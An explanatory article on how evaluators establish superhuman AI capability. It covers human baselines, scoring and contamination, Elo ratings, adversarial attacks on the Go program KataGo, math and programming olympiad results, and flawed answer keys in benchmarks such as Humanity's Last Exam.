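# How evaluators demonstrate superhuman reasoning and capability in AI systems

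## What "superhuman" means and what a demonstration has to show

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than a particular group of humans under specified conditions. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1970s. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, met this definition in 1997, when it won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Superhuman performance is harder to establish for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions on almost any subject, write software and attempt mathematical proofs, and people now argue about whether they outdo lawyers, doctors or scientists, whose work has no agreed scoring system.

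Evaluators at AI companies, universities and independent institutes try to settle such arguments with evidence. They give models exams written for people, stage contests, pay experts to do the same work as the models, and examine results that no human had reached. The word "superhuman" has no definite meaning until somebody names the task, the humans being compared and the conditions.

### Better than which humans

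The reference group is the humans an AI system is compared with, and the human baseline is their measured performance on the same task. Writers on AI choose very different reference groups. *Superhuman?*, a One Useful Thing newsletter essay from the era of OpenAI's GPT-4, uses the word for systems that are better than most humans, or most experts. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, reserves it for systems far better than the top humans.

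Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale of performance levels in *Position*. A system is "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" only when it outperforms everyone. The percentiles count only adults who have the skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people fluent in English. On this scale, Deep Blue is "exceptional" and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is "superhuman".

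*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard for claims about general intelligence. The standard can also be a group of people. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recent forecasting studies define "superforecaster level" as the pooled predictions of several experts.

An invented score shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose a system gets 84 out of 100 multiple-choice questions about rare diseases right.

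| Reference group | Invented score | Is 84 superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 30 | Yes |
| Typical specialist | 70 | Yes |
| Best of 50 specialists | 80 | Apparently, by four questions |
| Five specialists conferring | 90 | No |
| All of humanity | Unknown | Nobody can say |

"All of humanity" is ambiguous as well as unmeasured. It can mean every living person individually, as on the ladder of Morris and colleagues, or everything that people could achieve by working together. Even the best individual's performance is hard to estimate. The top scorer among 50 specialists probably had some luck, which sets the bar too high, but is probably not the best specialist in the world, which sets it too low. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind protocol, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer percentiles to the sample's maximum, partly because the uncertainty around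 a maximum is hard to quantify.

Real scores can also look better or worse depending on the comparison group. OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A later analysis, reported by One Useful Thing, put it in the 69th percentile of all test-takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed, which makes it about average among qualified lawyers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the decisive weakness of claims that AI surpasses "humans" is that their success depends on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class".

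### Better in what way

An AI system can surpass people by giving better answers, but also by being faster, cheaper or broader in what it can do. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to always measure response speed but report it separately from cognitive ability, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Taking cost into account can reverse the result of a comparison. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times, at roughly $3,000 a puzzle, while a person solves one for about $5.

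Breadth separates a superhuman tool from what many writers call superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all domains of human interest, which rules out AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" for an AI that far exceeds humans in some applications and falls far below them in others. Superhuman performance on one task is therefore no evidence about how a system will perform on another.

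Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. It is harder to isolate because a system can get right answers without it. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning where researchers reported in 2019 that statistical associations in the questions could reveal the answers. Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes two styles of testing. Performance-oriented evaluation reports how well a system did on a test, such as the share of mazes it solved. Capability-oriented evaluation tries to infer the underlying ability, such as the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which requires knowing how hard each maze was and why.

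Evaluators can alter familiar problems to test whether a model's success depends on that familiarity. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) did this with advanced mathematics. Changing the core of a problem made models fail far more of the problems they could otherwise solve than renaming its symbols did. This suggests that some of the original successes relied on familiarity with the particular problem. A rewritten problem may also be harder, and the paper tests that explanation separately.

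Many evaluators set aside how a system reaches its answers. Morris and colleagues define their levels by what a system accomplishes, whatever the process inside it. This is good enough for someone deciding whether to rely on AlphaFold's protein structures, but not for a claim that a model reasons better than people, because that claim implies the model will also succeed on problems unlike the ones in the test.

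### Four conditions for a convincing demonstration

A convincing demonstration needs a well-defined task, a fair human comparison, trustworthy scoring, and a result that does not depend on memorised answers or a single lucky run.

Defining the task means deciding, before the system runs, which questions count and what success is. Otherwise, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, whoever makes the claim can widen or narrow the set of tasks afterwards. The definition must also fit the conclusion. Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it cannot read. The test may work well for people, but it doesn't measure the intelligence the dog has. With language models, the mismatch can inflate the score. A bar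 exam separates stronger law students from weaker ones partly because memorising law is hard for them, but memory is a model's largest advantage. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 conference articles on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI), warns that unrecognised weak links between a test and the ability it is meant to measure lead to poorly supported scientific claims.

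Burnell and colleagues ask that people in a human comparison get the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the machine. Evaluations often fall short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of human baselines that found small or convenience samples, different questions for humans and models, and scores reported without any measure of uncertainty. Identical conditions are not always the right ones, however. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which is best compared with a person whose car has modern driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative. Evaluators also work to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, time and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. The comparison is unfair if the human participants are bored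 and get a flat fee however well they do.

Scoring involves three things that are easily confused. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. The answer key is what the evaluator treats as correct, and keys contain errors. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer matches the key or meets the standard. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that authority is too concentrated when a company picks the test, runs it and announces the outcome, but adds that this is not evidence that the result is false.

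A model can give memorised answers if it has seen the questions or answers before or during the test, which is called contamination. Outsiders often cannot rule this out, because developers keep much of their training data secret. Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen told Science News that only releasing those data could prove or disprove a leak. Evaluators usually guard against contamination by using a private set of questions that no developer has seen.

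Luck needs a different defence. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, above all a task with many steps, so evaluators should run it several times and report the spread. They also need enough questions. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which demands that a superintelligent system beat teams of experts under identical constraints, gives a usable formula for the margin:

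m = (average score of the system − average score of the humans) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. A margin of 2 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence standard. In the invented example where the system beat the best specialist by 84 to 80, suppose the system was right and the specialist wrong on 14 questions, and the reverse was true on 10. Then s is about 0.49, the denominator is about 0.049, and m is about 0.8, so the lead could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, the evaluator would need around 600 questions to reach a margin of 2.

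### What humans know about the answer

How an evaluator can meet these conditions depends on what humans know, and there are three situations.

Scoring is easy when humans already know the answer, as with exam questions, or when the rules of a game decide the winner. But no system can score above full marks on an exam, however capable it is.

Humans can sometimes check answers they could not have found themselves. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, since a mathematician can often follow such a proof step by step.

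Sometimes humans can neither produce a better answer nor judge the one they are given. A doctor, for example, may be unable to improve on an unfamiliar treatment plan or tell whether it is good. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that as tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, the people judging the output may need a model's help to find its errors. Evaluators then have to rely on indirect evidence. Some of these tasks become checkable later. Anyone can check a forecast, for instance, once the outcome is known.

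The middle situation exists because of the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking one. Factoring is a clear example. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. Everyone in the room could follow the multiplication, but Cole later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

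Computers can factor larger numbers than people can, but factoring is still much harder than checking the factors. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, explains that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two primes set as a public challenge. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes the check as a single division on a calculator. Factoring the slightly smaller RSA-250 in 2020 reportedly took months on tens of thousands of computers.

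Anyone who can check answers can in principle find them by trying candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that the gap between checking and finding is the amount of searching required. Factoring a 260-digit number by trying every possible value of its smaller factor would mean testing around 10^130 candidates. Mathematicians have much better methods, but the search is still enormous. Whether a shortcut always exists for problems whose answers can be checked quickly is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

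Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, while testing its benefits would take years. Producing an answer can also be easier than checking one when many answers are right. In an example based on *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), drawing two networks that differ in structure is easy because almost any two will do, but deciding whether two given networks are the same network drawn differently is much harder. Wei also notes that people can make checking easier than solving by working in advance. For example, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, even for someone who could never have solved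 it.

Models also seem to benefit from the gap, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judge their own steps, while human annotators determined which steps were correct. Each model consistently judged steps correctly more often than it wrote correct steps. But a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the result shows only that the models judge better than they would by approving everything.

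An answer that is hard to find and easy to check is also not enough to prove ability. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposed that an AI set an exam for humanity, with questions that no expert can answer and answers that everyone can verify. But any laptop can produce such a question by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. The essay's author later added a requirement that the AI solve its own exam without the key, so that it can't rely on answers it used to construct the questions.

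### Could superhuman ability go unnoticed?

Manheim argues that for many tasks, human grading could stop working once AI systems surpass the graders. He imagines evaluators in 1970 who measure chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The method would have worked for decades, because the grandmasters were better than the programs. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, since the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. A decade later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess evaluation avoided this problem only because programs can play one another and the rules determine who won.

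Manheim's next example is medical. Suppose a program detects a cancer that no radiologist can see on the scan. The evaluator, who scores against the radiologists' labels, records a false alarm and lowers the program's score for a correct answer. Someone could discover the mistake if they followed the patient for a year. The problem is worse for treatment. If a program recommends a drug that doctors consider harmful, they reject the advice and the patient never takes the drug, so there is no outcome that could prove the doctors wrong.

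The arithmetic supports him. Say that a panel labels 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. If the panel's labels are used as the answer key, a program that copies every label scores 100%, and a program that labels every scan correctly scores 95%. Any evaluation that treats human judgement as final has this flaw, and so do some formal definitions. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) requires that human experts never judge a superhuman system's strategy to be below average, which could disqualify a program for a brilliant move the experts did not understand.

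Manheim concludes that when systems become superhuman in most domains "we won't know it", but his examples don't fully support this. He concedes that we can recognise superhuman performance in games, in mathematics, and in driving, where accident counts provide a measure that doesn't depend on expert opinion. He does not discuss testing medical systems with a randomised trial, which could compare outcomes for patients who follow the program's advice with outcomes for patients who follow their doctors' advice. Such a trial is possible in principle, though it faces a serious obstacle because doctors and ethics committees would have to approve a treatment they believe to be inferior. Manheim's argument applies fully where human opinion is the only standard for judging an answer and no later event can show that opinion to be wrong.

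### Measuring ability by rarity

Romero and colleagues take a different approach to the problem of reference groups. They propose to express a level of ability as the rarity of the humans who could match it, counted against the population of the whole world. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5. "Better than humans" then gives way to a number, and nobody has to decide who counts as an expert.

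Nobody has tested the whole world, so the team estimated p. They took questions with known human success rates from five sources, including school tests and adult reasoning tests. A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales, such as attention and knowledge. Language models then estimated how the world's population would do, based on the results and a description of the people who took the test.

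To check the estimates, the team gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the full sample's success rate, which the team already knew. On ICAR, a public-domain reasoning test, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 from assuming that the subgroup was typical. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' TIMSS estimates correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the raw subgroup results, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse.

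Those errors matter most at the levels few people reach, which are the levels any claim of superhuman ability depends on. An average error of three percentage points is larger than the success rate at level 2. Errors on very hard questions may well be smaller, but tests written for schoolchildren and the general public contain few such questions. Romero and colleagues also found that no single base fits every ability. The fitted base was about 32 for volume, roughly the amount of material a task involves, and about 5 for knowledge. Level 3 would therefore mean one person in 33,000 for volume and about one in 130 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was near 1, so the levels hardly separate people at all.

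Another problem is that rarity reflects opportunity as well as ability. Very few people can read Old Norse, mainly because very few have tried to learn it, so a scale based on rarity would give a model that reads it a high level for an unremarkable feat. The percentiles used by Morris and colleagues avoid this by counting only people who have the skill, but that reopens the argument about whom to count.

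The scale also doesn't answer Manheim's point, since somebody still has to mark the questions. With about eight billion people alive, a base-10 scale ends just below level 10, at a single person, and can't distinguish between systems that surpass that person. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes dropping the human anchor for a similar reason and measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That could rank machines against each other, but it can't show that any of them is superhuman unless humans are included in the comparison. Chess has had both kinds of evidence for decades. Matches against people established that programs had surpassed the best players, and games between programs have measured how far beyond those players the programs have gone.

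## Games and competitions against the best humans

The rules of a game determine who wins, whatever anyone thinks of how the players played. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go professionals. Commentators thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Experts grading each move would have marked it down, as in Manheim's imagined chess evaluation, but AlphaGo won the game.

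Contests also tend to provide a fair human comparison. The organisers fix the task and conditions beforehand, and the human players have usually prepared for years and badly want to win. Forecasting tournaments have similar advantages, although real-world events decide who wins them.

### Turning results into ratings

To say how much better one player is than another, chess federations use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Every player has a number, and the difference d between two players' numbers predicts the stronger player's average score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts half:

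E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). E is 0.5 for equally rated players, about 0.91 for a gap of 400 points, and about 0.99 for a gap of 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies the higher-rated player's odds, E/(1 − E), by ten.

Evaluators can use the formula to rate a program that is far too strong for any human. Suppose program B scores 91% against the human champion and program A scores 91% against program B. Then A is 800 points above the champion, though it has never played a person. Direct games would measure this gap poorly. If there are no draws, a player 800 points stronger has about a 37% chance of winning 100 games in a row, and a player 1,200 points stronger has about a 90% chance, so 100 straight wins would not establish whether the gap was 800 or 1,200 points.

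Chaining results like this assumes that strength is a single quantity. Whoever beats the player who beat the champion should also beat the champion.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, by 4–2. It won the 1997 rematch by 3½–2½, a margin equivalent to only about 58 Elo points. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, he would have won the match. Six games were too few to establish which was stronger, and the case for superhuman chess rests more on later results. In 2005, for example, the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the world's top ten players, by 5½–½.

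AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, 3–0 in 2017. Later Go programs learned mostly or entirely by playing against themselves, and professionals now study with them.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest of these programs that anyone can download. Its strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. They then trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

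The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights, and it could only make legal moves. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games, but only against a KataGo that did no search, and it lost all 1,000 games played after KataGo was given a simple patch.

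The second adversary exploits a deeper flaw. It steers KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search lowered that rate only slowly, to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a setting at which one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

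The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary easily, because it plays ordinary Go badly. The results therefore form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo.

Humans can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and, playing without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the public server KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. The adversary itself, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against one of those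 programs, Leela Zero, so humans who understood the strategy applied it to new opponents more successfully than the adversary did.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained KataGo over nine rounds, with attacker and defender taking turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the vulnerability.

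| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same version | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same version | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
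| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The defences made attacks require more resources, and the drop from 81% to 4% shows that extra search can defeat a particular attacker. But none of the defences stopped every new attacker, and a human expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand. The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, so more recent versions may resist these attacks better.

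The test is arguably harsher than anything human champions face, because nobody can practise against a frozen copy of Ke Jie, and a person who lost twice to the same trick would watch out for it in the third game. This is a good reason not to conclude that professionals are stronger than KataGo overall. But people don't make this mistake. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo still fell for variants of it after training on many examples.

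KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play ordinary Go, but worse than an amateur in a kind of position that ordinary games rarely reach. A match against a champion could never have revealed this weakness, because champions try to play good moves and good moves don't lead to such positions. Winning such a match supports a claim about typical play, but a claim about every possible opponent requires tests by people or programs that deliberately look for weaknesses. Consistency tests on chess programs are another way to look for them. This kind of uneven reliability also occurs outside games.

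### Mathematics and programming contests

Olympiad entrants work separately on the same new problems, and the organisers compare their scores. Programming contests come close to the objectivity of chess, because a computer runs each submitted program on test cases that the contestants can't see. Mathematics contests still need people to read the proofs.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours a day and seven points for each complete proof. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four problems, enough for a silver-medal score. But *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, in Popular Science, reports that the system needed two to three days of computation.

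A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, this time within the contestants' time limit and with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. IMO graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score in a statement quoted by Dawn. OpenAI did not take part in the official event and had former medallists mark its proofs. Both systems earned gold-level scores, as did about 10% of the human contestants, but five students got full marks. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was about covering a 2025×2025 grid with tiles. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 569 of the 630 students scored zero on that problem and only six solved it completely.

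In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. Xiaohongshu said its result came from the IMO's official judging process, according to GMA Network. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The systems therefore tied with the best students and did better than about 99% of an extremely strong field. The IMO results so far don't show AI beating the best students, and the contest can't show which is stronger when both get the maximum 42 points.

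Programming contests have produced clearer wins. At the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer and have five hours. In 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini model solved 10 in a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams. The combined time can exceed five hours because the contest adds up the time taken to reach each solution. The AI systems ran separately from the human teams but under ICPC supervision. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system received the same problem documents and the same five hours, and an official judge evaluated its submissions in parallel with the human entries.

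There is no 2026 result to compare with these. ICPC now lists the 2026 finals, in Dubai, for April 2027.

The best evidence so far comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming olympiad for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models and run during the August 2026 contest, which makes it very unlikely that the solutions were in its training data. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, the system scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the top human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Ginsburg believes this is the first time an AI system has outscored the best human contestant on an IOI problem set. Nobody reached 600, so the maximum score did not limit the measured lead of about 37 points.

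"The same conditions" usually means the same time limit and submission rules, but not the same resources. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* explains that OpenAI's ICPC entry was an ensemble of models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. A company can run many copies of a model at once, which three students sharing one keyboard can't match.

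Ginsburg's results on the previous year's IOI problems show how much the procedure around a model can matter. After training, a small model scored 291 points, below the gold threshold of 438.3. The same model scored 468 when a procedure had it generate many solutions, test them and refine them using the feedback. A contest score therefore measures a model together with the procedure and computing power around it. The score is enough to show that the whole system outperformed the humans within five hours, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the model would do on a single attempt.

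Official grading establishes only that the submitted answers are right. Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, reports that some mathematicians were cautious about the 2025 IMO results because the companies had disclosed so little about their models. To interpret a score, an outsider would want to know how many candidate solutions the system produced for each problem and who or what chose the one to submit.

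### Beyond the rules and the hardest problem

Deep Blue could only play chess, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI used general-purpose reasoning models at the 2025 IMO, and OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each competition. Success in both mathematics and programming makes it less likely that the models had only learned how to do well in one contest. The IOI system supports a narrower conclusion because its developers specialised it for contest programming, starting from 22,000 selected problems.

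Even when a general-purpose model wins an olympiad medal, the result is weak evidence that it can do work without fixed rules, such as scientific research. Contest problems are fully stated and guaranteed to have a solution, which strong students can usually find within hours. A scientist has to decide which question is worth asking, often works with misleading data, and may spend a year on something that turns out to be impossible. Olympiads don't test how well a system handles these difficulties.

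Contests such as olympiads also can't measure ability beyond what their hardest problem requires, whereas in chess or Go a better opponent can always raise the standard. Organisers can set harder problems, and the ICPC finals already include some that nearly every team fails to solve. But they need a reliable solution to each problem before they can use it, which in practice has meant setting problems that people have already solved.

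## Exams with known answers

Most academic subjects have no olympiad, so evaluators usually write an exam to test AI systems in them. As with olympiads, the main limit is that somebody has to know the answer to every question beforehand. Exams are also more likely to contain mistakes. Hundreds of contestants and coaches study each olympiad problem, and one of them would soon notice a wrong official answer, while a benchmark question may have had only one or two careful readers.

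### Writing, filtering, hiding and grading

The best-known exam for AI is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Their 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects. Because the contributors had to supply the answers, full marks would show that a system can answer what about a thousand specialists can answer together. No single person can do that, so a high score is evidence of superhuman breadth, but it can't show that the system is better than each specialist at their own questions.

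Evaluators then filter out easy questions. The HLE organisers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, and Scale Labs describes using models with web search to find and replace questions whose answers were easy to look up. Selecting questions this way guarantees low scores at first, so the earliest results are poor evidence of how models would do on ordinary questions in the same fields.

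Human experts filtered the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* recounts that many experts reviewed each question and tried to answer one another's, which established that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. This was expensive, but the test continued to differentiate the best models for about two years.

Evaluators usually guard against contamination by keeping questions or answers private, but this prevents outsiders from correcting errors in the answer key. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, recommend keeping the live questions secret while publishing the methods, the question writers' credentials and the results of contamination tests.

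The last step is grading, which on most exams covers only the final answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a right answer can come from invalid reasoning. A grading program can also reject a right answer because of how it is written. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the benchmark PHYBench. A model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and got no credit because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

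### What wrong keys do to a score

As with the mislabelled scans described earlier, wrong answer keys cap even a perfect solver's score. A solver who answers a fraction a of the questions correctly scores roughly a(1 − w), where w is the fraction of keys that are wrong. If 20% of the keys are wrong, a solver with 100% true accuracy scores about 80%, and one with 90% scores about 72%. A score well above the cap is a warning sign, because the solver must be reproducing the key's mistakes. A model might do that by memorising the key, and a human expert by sharing the question writer's misconceptions.

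Filtering questions against models increases the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the organisers discard every question on which a model's answer matches the key. If the model can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of them survive. Nearly all 50 faulty questions survive too, because a correct answer doesn't match their keys. This raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%. With a model that solves 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the surviving questions would be faulty. Expert review can remove some of them, but the reviewers start with a much worse set than the one originally submitted.

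### Humanity's Last Exam since 2025

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* reported that every model scored below 10%. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report a best score of 8% on the full set. By April 2025 the top score on the text-only questions was 18.6% (± 1.6 points), according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. The test conditions differed, but hardly enough to explain a ninefold rise.

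Several groups have found that many of the answer keys are wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts then made the decision. 668 questions passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which produced 1,143 corrected questions. Some of these may have needed changes only to the worked solution. The reviewers could not settle the remaining 689.

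Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If nearly all of the gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the exam. A perfect solver could then expect to score at most around 75% against the original answer key, and Claude Fable 5.2 may already be close to that. This estimate is rough because a system can sometimes match the key on a badly worded question, and the exam's makers may have corrected some answers since.

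The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have released a refined 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). No person has a comparable score on either version, and it is not obvious which human baseline to use for an exam in 100 subjects.

### The Yale audit of six physics benchmarks

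Models scored badly on physics benchmarks, but physicists who used them at work found them very capable. To investigate this discrepancy, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, had faculty members and graduate researchers examine questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks.

A reviewer first decided whether the question was well posed and the answer key correct. If either was flawed, the case counted as a benchmark error, even if the model's answer was also wrong. If both were sound, a right answer that the grader had rejected counted as a grader error, and a wrong answer counted as a model error. Of 308 errors, the reviewers attributed 194 to the benchmarks, 95 to graders and 19 to the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

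The scores below are mean@4, the average over four attempts, except that CritPt's original score averages five.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
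| Physics questions in HLE | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores in each row are not always computed on the same questions. On the first four benchmarks, the reviewers examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and the team dropped the faulty ones, which automatically raises the score. On the HLE physics questions, the original 47.3% is about 95 correct answers. The team dropped 86 questions, and 95 correct out of the remaining 116 would already be 82%. Dropping questions could therefore account for the whole rise, and the corrected score depends on the reviewers having been right to reject those 86.

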